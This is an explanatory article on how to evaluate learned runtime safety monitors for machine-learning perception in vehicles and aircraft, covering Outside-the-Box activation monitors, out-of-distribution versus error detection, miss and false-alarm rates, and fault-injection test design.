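# Testing learned safety monitors before relying on them

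## What a learned safety monitor is and why it may fail

A safety monitor checks another part of a machine while the machine is running and triggers a protective response when it detects danger. Robots and vehicles already carry such monitors, which usually follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned safety monitor watches a machine-learning model, using a decision rule that engineers fitted to data with machine learning. In most published work, that model interprets camera images for a car, a drone or an aircraft. If a car's model mistakes a 50 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign, the monitor should raise an alarm before the car speeds up.

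It is hard to know how often the monitor would do so. The monitor is also learned from data, so it can be wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and a car with a poor monitor may be little safer than a car with none.

### The model, the monitor and the reaction

The model takes an image and returns a prediction, such as the class of a road sign or a box around a pedestrian. The monitor examines some part of this process and accepts or rejects the prediction. The rest of the system then reacts to that verdict. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, studied the simplest reaction, in which the system discards rejected predictions and uses accepted ones.

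When a monitor cancels a prediction, the car is still moving and needs a fallback. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found that the usual fallback is to give control back to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing over control is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway. Some faults allow gentler responses, such as removing fog from the image with software and running the model again, or switching to a backup sensor. An alarm therefore has drawbacks even when it is justified, and an unjustified alarm has the same drawbacks with no benefit.

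Engineers accept the added complication of a monitor because they cannot show in advance that the model will always work correctly. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes monitors as part of a safety net around a component whose safety is difficult to assure at design time. Test images have labels, so anyone can count the model's errors, but the images a car captures on the road have none, so the monitor has to work from indirect signs that a prediction is probably wrong.

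### Why engineers do not simply write a rule

Rule-based monitors work very well for some hazards. To keep a mobile robot from colliding with a person, for example, a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and stop the robot when there is no margin left. The rule doesn't depend on the inner workings of any machine-learning model, so it works just as well on a robot that has one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) points out that engineers can also verify such a monitor and authorities can certify it.

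The braking rule needs an independent source of observation (the laser) and a safety property that someone can write down in terms of what that source measures. Image recognition tends to lack both. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can detect an object but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle. Stopping for every object would be safe in a narrow sense but would make the car nearly useless. The camera images contain the information needed to tell them apart, but no engineer can write a rule over raw pixel values that does so, which is why the car has a learned model.

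A second sensor helps with part of the problem. Researchers have used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to check whether a model has outlined the road correctly, and a second camera to find objects that a detector missed. These checks rely on geometry, so they cannot verify purely semantic information, such as which number is printed on a sign.

Rules about the model's output can help too. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that follows objects over time and raises a warning when a nearby pedestrian vanishes from the output without having left the region of interest. In the paper's experiments, this monitor gave a warning in over 93% of the failure cases and no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Those are good results for a written rule, but the rule detects inconsistency, so it would miss the error if a model misread the same sign in the same way in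 every frame.

Practitioners also struggle to find suitable conditions for runtime checks, which emerged as a distinct problem in the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). Interviewees also warned against relying on the monitor alone for safety. When no one can write down a suitable condition, engineers try to extract one from data by building a learned monitor.

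### Three places to look

A learned monitor can examine the model's input, internal activations or output, and this choice determines which errors the monitor could catch.

An input monitor examines the image before the model processes it. Dario and colleagues built one for a model that finds the runway during an aircraft's landing approach. It uses four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They computed these properties for every training image, fitted a distribution to each property, and used a cut-off such as 1% to mark extreme values. At runtime, an image with any property beyond its cut-off triggers an alarm. Such simple statistics are well suited to detecting fog, bad light and faulty sensors. They are much weaker at detecting an unfamiliar object in good light, so researchers have turned to autoencoders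 for that, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild ordinary images and that rebuild strange ones badly. A safety team can develop an input monitor without using or changing the model. But because the monitor examines only the image, it gives the same result whichever model it is paired with, even though two models can fail on different images.

Activations are the numbers that a network's artificial neurons produce as an image passes through its layers. Many researchers prefer to monitor activations because they reflect how the specific model processed the specific image. It is hard to choose which layer to monitor and how to use its activations. According to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, different choices work best on different datasets, and the field has no settled guidance.

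Output monitors need the least computation. A classifier usually gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the highest score falls below a threshold. But a network can give a wrong class a score close to 1. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three classes of clothing and then showed it images of a fourth. The network tended to give the unknown garments the same extreme scores as the known ones, so only a very high threshold could reject them. The experiments used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99.

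### Outside-the-Box, step by step

Henzinger and colleagues proposed monitoring a network's internal activations instead. Their method is simple enough to follow by hand and was still in use in 2026, when Dario and colleagues applied a version of it to their runway detector. It is based on the assumption that the layers near a network's output respond similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of different classes. If that is true, an image of something unknown should produce an unusual response.

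To build the monitor, engineers run labelled images through a trained network, normally its training images. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, one per neuron. They sort these lists by class, and within each class a clustering algorithm groups the lists that lie close together. For each group, the engineers note the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached. These ranges form a box with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

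At runtime, the network classifies a new image, and the monitor compares the resulting activations with the boxes for the predicted class. If a single box contains all the activations, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

The paper gives an example with a layer of only two neurons. Five training images of one class produced the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box for this class therefore runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts activations of (0.02, 0.35) but raises an alarm for (0.02, 0.45), because the second value is above 0.39. It also raises an alarm for (0.40, 0.48), even though these activations fall within the box of the other class in the example, because it checks only the boxes of the class that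 the network predicted.

Real layers are larger. The last hidden layers in two of the networks that Henzinger and colleagues used had 40 and 84 neurons. Their paper illustrates the boxes in two dimensions, but the monitor checks every neuron in the layer. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions before benchmarking the method in 2021, so their results strictly apply to a variant of it.

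The monitor never raises an alarm on an image used to build its boxes, so the lack of false alarms on that data doesn't show how often it will raise them on new images. A new image that the network classifies correctly may well fall just outside a box. In principle, more data fixes this, because each additional image can only enlarge the boxes, and once they stop growing, every remaining alarm is genuine. In practice, data is limited. For a set of German traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser clusters and enlarge every box by 10%.

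Enlarging the boxes can make the monitor miss more unknown objects. Even a tight box encloses combinations of activation values that no training image produced, and a larger box encloses more of them. The monitor does not flag an unknown object whose activations fall there. Clustering helps by replacing one large box with several tighter ones, but Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that activations inside a box prove nothing about the image's class.

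Outside-the-Box has a further limitation that matters for safety. It is designed to detect novelty, meaning images of classes that the network never learned. Henzinger and colleagues treated detecting ordinary mistakes on known classes as a separate, complementary task. When a network confuses a worn 50 sign with an 80 sign, the activations may look entirely normal for an 80 sign, and then the monitor accepts the error.

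### Monitors that learn from failures

Engineers can instead train the monitor on examples of failure. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces this approach to a time before deep learning, when researchers trained an "evaluator" to predict whether a program had estimated a person's pose correctly. In the modern form, the monitor is a second network trained on the first network's successes and failures. It runs alongside the first network and predicts whether that network has interpreted the current image correctly. Later projects applied the approach to drones, to predict when their navigation was about to fail.

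An accurate model makes few errors for a monitor to learn from. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, got round this by degrading images artificially. They began with 4,110 small images of speed signs, on which their sign classifier was 98% accurate, and added haze and blur, two influences likely to reduce its accuracy on the road. Applying each at five strengths, including zero, gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. They then measured the classifier's accuracy under each combination and gave all images from that combination the same label: normal operation if accuracy was 70% or above (15 combinations), reduced speed if it was between 40% and 70% (seven), or an end to autonomous driving if it was below 40% (three). They trained a new network to assign these labels from the image alone, and it chose the right label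 for 92% of held-out images.

That figure is not the share of errors that the monitor catches, because the labels describe conditions, which are only a rough guide to whether the classifier misreads a single image. In a combination where the classifier is 75% accurate, it misreads a quarter of the images, and all of them are still labelled "normal operation". The test was also easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so versions of the same photographs almost certainly ended up in both the training and held-back sets, with the same haze and blur at the same strengths. They call these initial experiments and say that more realistic examples have to follow.

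Outside-the-Box builds its boxes without any data from failures, so its monitor uses "unusual" as a stand-in for "wrong". The monitor of Vardal and colleagues does learn from degraded performance, but only from the kinds that its designers thought to produce. Neither that monitor nor the classifier would have been trained on darkness, snow on the sign or a sticker over one digit.

### Why the monitor is itself uncertain

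Much of the uncertainty comes from the data. Ferreira and colleagues observed in 2021 that engineers usually develop such a monitor from the same training data as the model. If that data contains no snow, both may fail together when it snows. The data also tends to consist of cases the model got right. Outside-the-Box discards the images that the network got wrong, because experiments suggested that doing so reduces missed detections. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the monitor with no direct evidence about what it is supposed to detect.

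Somebody then has to set the threshold. Data alone does not determine the size of the boxes, the 1% cut-off on brightness, or the 70% and 40% boundaries for speed signs. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that other boundaries could have produced more missed hazards or more false warnings. They add that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that gives too many false warnings.

The underlying problem is that learned monitors lack a specification. A reviewer can check a braking program against the rule it must implement. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes monitors that have a clear safety specification, which can act as plain alarms, from monitors for machine-learning systems, which have only samples and must predict from them whether the current input is safe. Outside-the-Box has no specification of which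 images should trigger it, so a reviewer can confirm that the program computes the boxes correctly and still not know whether the boxes catch errors.

Learned monitors can also fail in the same ordinary ways as any other monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information, interrupted service, alert overload, incomplete coverage and incorrect thresholds.

### The problem as Ferreira and colleagues put it

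The 2021 paper by Ferreira and colleagues argued that confidence in a learned monitor is an open issue for the same reason that confidence in the model is: both inherit the uncertainties of machine learning. The paper called it essential to estimate a monitor's efficiency before including it in a safety system. For safety, efficiency means how well the monitor catches the model's errors and protects the system, and how many false alarms it raises. The paper's benchmark also measured the computing time and memory that each monitor used.

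They said the estimate should consider all the situations that could lead the model into error and should rest on metrics designed for monitors. The first requirement cannot be fully met on an open road, where no one can list everything a camera may encounter. It is still the right goal, because a monitor that does well in haze may be useless against an unknown object, and an estimate that covers only haze would hide this.

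Ferreira and colleagues tried three monitors, including their variant of Outside-the-Box, on 79 test datasets. The monitors were no more accurate than a random one. In their 2024 survey, they still found conflicting experimental results and no basis for a firm conclusion about which techniques work.

### A running example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the basic measures. A traffic-sign model classifies 100,000 labelled images and gets 1,000 wrong, while a learned monitor runs alongside it throughout.

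| Invented example | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model is right | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of the model's errors on which the monitor raises no alarm, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which it raises an alarm, 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. The undetected error rate is the same 100 missed errors as a share of all 100,000 images, or 0.1%.

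Only the undetected error rate depends directly on how good the model is. It equals the model's error rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate, here 1% × 10% = 0.1%. If the same monitor were used with a model that errs on 5% of images, the undetected error rate would rise to 0.5% even if the miss rate stayed at 10%. The miss rate might also change, since the worse model may make errors that are harder for the monitor to detect.

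The table also shows why Ferreira and colleagues asked for metrics designed for evaluating monitors. Ordinary accuracy is the share of the monitor's verdicts, alarm or silence, that are right. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on the 99,000 images that the model classified correctly, for an accuracy of 99%. The monitor in the table catches nine errors in ten, but its accuracy is lower, at 94.95%.

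## Deciding what the monitor must detect

A safety team has to decide which images should trigger an alarm before it can count a monitor's misses and false alarms. In the running example, an alarm is correct when the model has misread the sign. Many published tests use a different criterion, and a monitor that does well by one criterion can do badly by another.

### Three possible targets

Suppose engineers designed the traffic-sign system for daylight and trained its model on signs from one country. At night, the monitor could reasonably raise an alarm because the car has left the conditions the engineers specified. In daylight, it could raise one because the camera has picked up a foreign sign unlike any in the training data, or because the model is misreading an ordinary, well-lit sign.

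The specified conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine-learning components in aircraft. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues used an ODD with four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in the image. The landing must take place in clear daylight with no fog or rain, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of numerical limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side.

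An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gave the remaining target a name: an input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the model gets it wrong. Their definitions use sets. Let X be all possible inputs, f(x) the model's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the right answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right:

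D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect OMS monitor returns 0 (accept) for every input in D_f and 1 (alarm) for every other input. A perfect OOD monitor does the same with D_ID, the set of all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

D_f depends on the model f, so the perfect OMS monitor changes if engineers retrain or replace the model. D_ID depends only on the task and the training data, so the perfect OOD monitor is the same for every model trained on that data, however well the model performs.

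Researchers began studying OOD detection because networks usually do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. If the unfamiliar inputs were nearly the same set as the inputs a network gets wrong, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would also detect errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that the two sets differ too much for this, and that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

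### No natural boundary for "out-of-distribution"

One difficulty is that nobody can say exactly where D_ID ends. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a ResNet-34, a common type of network, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 0.937 on the original test images. When they brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy fell to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379.

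This series has no clear point at which the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). At a factor of 2 they have clearly changed, but the network still classifies four in five correctly. Anyone who builds an OOD test from these images has to pick a factor, and the choice affects how good a monitor appears to be.

Other ways of separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) images also have problems. Some researchers asked two people to label images as OOD and kept those on which both agreed, but images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network. Checking mathematically whether an image lies within the region that the training images span doesn't help either, because ordinary test images almost always lie outside it, which leaves only the training images as unambiguously in-distribution.

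A team could also call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value. Vardal and colleagues set the boundaries for their speed-sign monitor in much this way, at 70% and 40%. This definition is clear, but it depends on the model and applies to sets of images, so the team cannot use it to decide whether the monitor should have raised an alarm on a particular image.

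Model errors are easier to identify. A team can run the model on labelled images and see which ones it gets wrong. But an image can be so badly corrupted that people disagree about whether it still shows a dog, which leaves no agreed right answer to compare with the model's.

### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

Even with an agreed boundary for what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), the OOD images would not be the same set as the images the model misclassifies. A model can classify an unfamiliar image correctly, and the system loses a usable prediction when an OOD monitor rejects it. An OOD monitor also accepts the model's errors on familiar images.

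The brightness figures show how large both effects can be. Suppose testers use 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones, and count all the brightened ones as OOD. The network misclassifies 63 of the originals. A perfect OOD monitor flags every brightened image and no original, with the following results.

| Brightness factor | Model errors caught | Model errors missed | Miss rate | Correct predictions rejected |
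|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 63 | 24% | 804 |
| 3 | 448 | 63 | 12% | 552 |
| 4 | 621 | 63 | 9% | 379 |

The monitor performs its assigned task perfectly in every row. At a factor of 2, it still misses a quarter of the model's errors, and the model made no error in about four in five of the cases the monitor flags.

An alarm on an image of an unknown class is justified under either definition, because the network cannot classify the image correctly. For example, a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs has no correct label for a frog. But even a perfect OOD monitor misses every mistake the network makes on cats and dogs.

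### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured these effects on three common research datasets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They paired the test images of each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test images, and three contained images deliberately altered to fool the network. They tested the 27 resulting combinations with two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

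The first experiment simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by using the known source of each image to flag every OOD image and accept the rest. The detector's recall was the share of the model's errors that it flagged, or 1 minus the miss rate. In the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, which should suit an OOD detector best, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of them. Recall was even lower for altered images and deliberate attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

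These results depend on the mix of images, and the mix in such tests favors OOD detection. The CIFAR-10 network makes 63 errors per 1,000 familiar images. If a test adds 1,000 images of unknown classes, all of which the network must get wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,063 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only ten, the same detector catches 10 of 73, or 14%. On a road where unknown objects are rare, a perfect OOD detector could miss most of the model's errors.

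The second experiment compared six real monitors: Outside-the-Box, a monitor based on the distance between activations (Mahalanobis), and four that use the network's output scores. Guérin and colleagues scored each monitor once on detecting OOD images and once on detecting errors, then used a statistical test to compare every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios. The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. ReAct, which clips extreme activations before computing the output scores, also showed clearer benefits when the target was errors. A team that wants to detect errors could therefore pick the wrong monitor if it relied on an OOD ranking.

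For the monitors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that best balanced recall and precision (the share of alarms that are justified). A deployed monitor would not have this advantage. The images were also small and simple, so the percentages may not hold for a car's camera. The logical point that the two sets differ does not depend on them.

The choice of target affects how engineers should build a monitor as well as how they should test it. They can reasonably fit a detector of unfamiliar data to all the training images, but they should fit an error detector only to the images that the model classifies correctly, as in Outside-the-Box. Guérin and colleagues tested the benefit by building a simple version of that monitor, without clustering, both with and without the misclassified images. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but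 a few outliers can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the monitor's average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, although the statistical test detected a slight loss. The gain is small, but it was consistent across the scenarios and takes almost no extra effort.

### Whether OOD detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

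The simulated detector did its own task perfectly, but real ones fall well short, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that there is no easy fix. Most popular detectors rely on the activations or output scores of a classifier trained only on the familiar classes. The classifier learns whatever separates those classes from each other, and nothing in its training pushes it to learn what separates them from everything else. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features it uses to tell dogs from cats.

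To demonstrate this, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the distance between activations scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its activations for the two overlapped.

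They also estimated the best result any detector of this type could achieve. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and OOD images, which gave it information a real detector would not have. On a difficult test set, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the activations of a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Detectors based on output scores also did badly. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they accepted over 60% of the OOD images on average across 14 networks.

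Some of these failures may count as successes if the monitor is meant to detect errors instead. ImageNet, a large photograph collection with one official label per image, includes many pictures that show several objects. Networks often label these pictures with low confidence, and detectors based on output scores could barely distinguish them from OOD images. An alarm on such a picture is a mistake for an OOD detector, because the picture is like those the network was trained on, but it may be useful for an error detector, because a network that gives two labels similar scores has a fair chance of choosing the wrong one.

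Li, Lu and colleagues call for methods that estimate directly whether an input comes from a different distribution, and do not conclude that everyone should switch to detecting errors. They also point out that many users would rather have a model that stays accurate when inputs change, as with scans from another hospital, than a monitor that flags the change. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most unknown classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

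Another remedy is to give the model an extra class for "anything else". In one test, a network had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and was trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. The extra class works when engineers can predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like, which is often impossible on a road.

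### Testing for both kinds of failure at once

A deployed model receives unfamiliar inputs and also makes ordinary mistakes, so some recent work tests for both together. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) describes the goal as accepting inputs that the model recognises correctly, while rejecting both new classes and inputs from known classes that the model misclassifies because their appearance has changed. It warns that improving the rejection of one type of failure may worsen the rejection of another.

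In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, a technique that pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and made it easier to detect unfamiliar images of handwritten digits. However, its confidence scores were worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. A test of how well unfamiliar images could be detected would have favoured the CutMix network without revealing that its ordinary mistakes are harder to catch.

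One proposed monitor gives each input two scores, one for familiarity and one for confidence in the prediction, and accepts the prediction only if both pass their thresholds. It was evaluated with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100 with very different out-of-distribution (OOD) images, confidence alone scored 57.0, and adding the best familiarity score raised this to 59.2. With OOD images that resembled the training data, F1 rose only from 67.4 to 67.7.

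These gains are best cases, because the F1 figures use the thresholds that work best on the test data, and adding a second score cannot lower the result when thresholds are chosen this way. In a separate trial with thresholds fixed in advance on other data, two scores still did better than either alone (26.0 against 24.4 and 24.9). Familiarity therefore adds some information about errors, mostly when the unfamiliar inputs are obviously strange, but it is a poor replacement for confidence. On the harder test, none of the OOD scores did better on its own than the network's highest class score, which is the simplest output monitor. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting errors.

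### The case for monitoring conditions and inputs

OOD and ODD monitoring still have practical advantages. A monitor that examines only the input can raise an alarm before the model has run, and it needs no label at runtime. Testing it can also take less work, because checking whether a monitor detects snow requires knowing only which images contain snow, whereas checking whether it detects the model's errors requires the right answer for every image.

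It is also reasonable to have the monitor detect unfamiliar inputs, so that it can catch objects nobody foresaw. A monitor trained on past errors has no examples of these objects, and the model is certain to be wrong about any that belong to an unknown class.

A monitor should arguably reject some correct predictions too. At the highest brightness level, the ResNet-34 was right 38% of the time. A perfect OMS monitor would accept all of those correct predictions, and a test based on errors would count an alarm on any of them as false. Yet few safety engineers would want to rely on a model under such conditions, even when its prediction is correct. The same reasoning supports ODD monitoring, since a model may still work outside its specified conditions, but its designers never set out to show that it would.

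The operational design domain is central to the method that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing for gaining confidence in learned components. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, treats out-of-distribution detection as part of the safety assessment. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidance names three things to monitor at runtime: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

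Specifying an operational design domain (ODD) is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA requires developers to define one but gives them no further guidance. When Dario and colleagues checked a public runway dataset against the approach cone in their own ODD, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside it. They removed the rest before training. Their ODD also excluded fog and rain, but a monitor can enforce a condition only if some sensor measures it. The dataset had no weather records, so their ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude.

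### A separate role for each monitor

Dario and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, propose using all three kinds of monitoring and giving each a different threat to detect.

| Monitor | What it should detect | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Conditions outside the specification | The input and other sensors, such as satellite positioning |
| OOD | Inputs within the specification but unlike the training data | The input and information about it, never the model |
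| OMS | Errors on inputs that look familiar | The model's activations or output |

The monitors work in sequence. The ODD monitor, usually a set of written rules, checks the conditions first. The OOD monitor then checks the image. If both accept, the model processes the image and the OMS monitor checks the result.

In the 2022 paper, OOD and OMS are two ways of scoring any monitor. Dario and colleagues also use the terms for two types of monitor, which differ in the data they examine. They bar OOD monitors from using the model's activations because an unusual activation could mean either that the image is strange or that the model has misinterpreted an ordinary one. Under their scheme, Outside-the-Box is an OMS monitor, although Henzinger and colleagues designed it to detect novelty.

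The scheme assumes that the training data lies within the ODD. Engineers are supposed to collect it that way, but more than a third of the runway images fell outside the ODD, and Dario and colleagues removed them.

The runway experiment used the same standard for all three monitors: a monitor should reject images the model gets wrong and accept those it gets right. The OOD monitor, which flags unfamiliar images, caught far more errors than the OMS monitor on most of the artificially corrupted images, though it also rejected many correct detections. An image's unfamiliarity can therefore help a monitor catch errors, but success at detecting unfamiliar images is a poor measure of how well the monitor works.

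Researchers use these terms differently. Valentin and colleagues call an image out-of-model-scope when the model's internal representation lacks features needed for the task, such as runway edges. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at distinguishing images with the runway in view from images with all four of its corners out of view. A model can find the runway and still misplace its corners, so this figure does not measure how well the monitor detects errors in the sense that Guérin and colleagues intended.

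A team can avoid much of this confusion by recording three facts about every test image: whether it meets the specified conditions, whether it resembles the training data by some stated rule, and whether the model got it right. An alarm is correct if the model got the image wrong, at least until the team also considers which errors are dangerous. The first two facts show where the monitor misses errors. In the running example, the monitor missed 100 of 1,000 errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 were on unfamiliar images and the monitor missed five of them, while the other 800 were on familiar images and it missed 95. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but it is 2.5% on unfamiliar images and almost 12% on the familiar ones that make up most of a journey.

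## Collecting situations in which the model fails

To measure a monitor's miss rate, a team needs images that the model gets wrong, and it also needs images that the model gets right, because only those can reveal false alarms. A good model makes few errors on an ordinary test set, and most of them occur in the same conditions as the training data. The team therefore has to search for other situations in which the model fails, starting from the harm that the system could do.

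### From hazards to a list of threats

In a hazard analysis, safety engineers ask how each function of a system could fail and what would happen next. Reading a 50 speed-limit sign as an 80 could cause a crash, whereas reading an 80 as a 50 would usually just slow traffic. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes a version of this analysis for classifiers, in which engineers examine how the model can confuse classes and rate the severity of the vehicle's resulting behavior. In related work on an obstacle detector, errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. The team can use results like these to decide where to collect the most images.

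The operational design domain (ODD) defines the range of conditions that the tests should cover. The approach cone that Dario and colleagues used for their runway detector sets limits on six quantities, including distance, roll and pitch. A test set with thousands of images taken at 1 nautical mile and none at 3 would leave part of that cone untested. Nobody can test every combination of conditions, but the team can check that no large region of the ODD is missing from the test set.

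A threat is a kind of input that can make the model fail. Ferreira and colleagues want testers to include every threat that the safety analysis identifies, and their survey describes five groups of threats.

**Errors on familiar data** are the model's mistakes on images like those it was trained on. Testers cannot easily create these mistakes, so they have to search for them among many ordinary labelled images.

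**Unknown classes.** A model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has no class for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. Testers usually create this threat by training the model on one dataset and adding images from another, or by withholding some of one dataset's classes from training. The unknown classes must not overlap with the training classes. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues used Belgian traffic signs as unknown classes for a model trained on German ones. Both countries use the red octagonal stop sign, so anyone copying this set-up should first remove the shared signs.

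**Changed conditions and sensor faults.** Fog, darkness, noise or a defective camera can change how familiar objects look. The original label still applies if the change is mild. If it is so severe that nothing can be recognised, as in a completely black image, the team has to decide in advance that any prediction counts as an error.

A model can fail on familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the training images all date from summer, or a truck lying on its side. Adding noise or blur to existing pictures cannot produce these cases, so testers have to photograph them, build them in a simulator, or keep all the winter images out of training and test on those.

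**Deliberate manipulation.** Someone may alter an image or an object to make the model fail. The survey treats this as a separate threat because such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too. Good results on fog and noise are therefore no evidence that a monitor protects against an attacker.

### Fault injection with FARM

Testers create many of these situations by fault injection, an established way to test systems that must keep working when something breaks. They introduce a fault on purpose, run the system and record how it behaves. The FARM scheme divides a test into four parts: the faults to introduce, the activations (inputs that exercise the system), the readouts (what the testers record) and the measures they calculate from the readouts.

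Ferreira and colleagues adapted FARM for their 2021 benchmark. The activations were ordinary images from public datasets of traffic signs and everyday objects, and the faults were rules for turning these images into unusual inputs. They applied 19 transformations at two strengths each, so that one dataset contained light snow, for example, and another heavy snow. To test unknown classes, they mixed two datasets. They kept the categories of threat in separate test datasets so that good results on one could not hide bad results on another.

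The testers then shuffled the images and ran the model and the monitor on them one at a time. Their records included the correct label, the model's prediction, the monitor's output and whether the system responded correctly, as well as computing time and memory use. This let them score the same run twice, once for detecting out-of-distribution images and once for catching the model's errors.

Injecting a fault does not guarantee that the model will fail, as the brightened images in the previous section showed, so testers have to check the model's answer on every altered image. On a real drive, fog can last for thousands of frames, and testers who shuffle the frames cannot tell whether the monitor would miss one error or a long run of them.

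### Where the test images come from

Fault injection in software is one of four common sources of test data, and each leaves something out.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | How errors and alarms change with the strength of a known fault | Whether real fog or a real camera defect has the same effect |
| Simulation | What happens in the same scene with and without the monitor, even when the scene is too dangerous to stage | How well the results carry over to real images |
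| Recorded failures | Errors that happened in real use | How common they are, and errors that nobody noticed |
| Field data | How often each situation occurs | Much about rare situations, or any error until someone labels the images |

Synthetic corruption requires little labeling work because the labels already exist. Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions at three strengths to 2,212 test images, producing 33,180 corrupted images. But the position and attitude data attached to each image stayed the same, so their ODD monitor, which checked only those data, could not detect any of the corruptions. Some of the corruptions were also easy for their OOD monitor to detect because they changed the simple image properties it checks. Blurring, for instance, removes edges, and the monitor rejected every image at the two higher strengths of one type of blur. Real conditions may be harder to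 detect.

Simulated scenes differ from real ones, a problem engineers call the reality gap. The runway experiment has a similar limitation. The model had learned only from synthetic images, so Dario and colleagues left the real footage out of their test to avoid having to adapt the model to it. Their results therefore do not show how well the monitors would work with a real camera.

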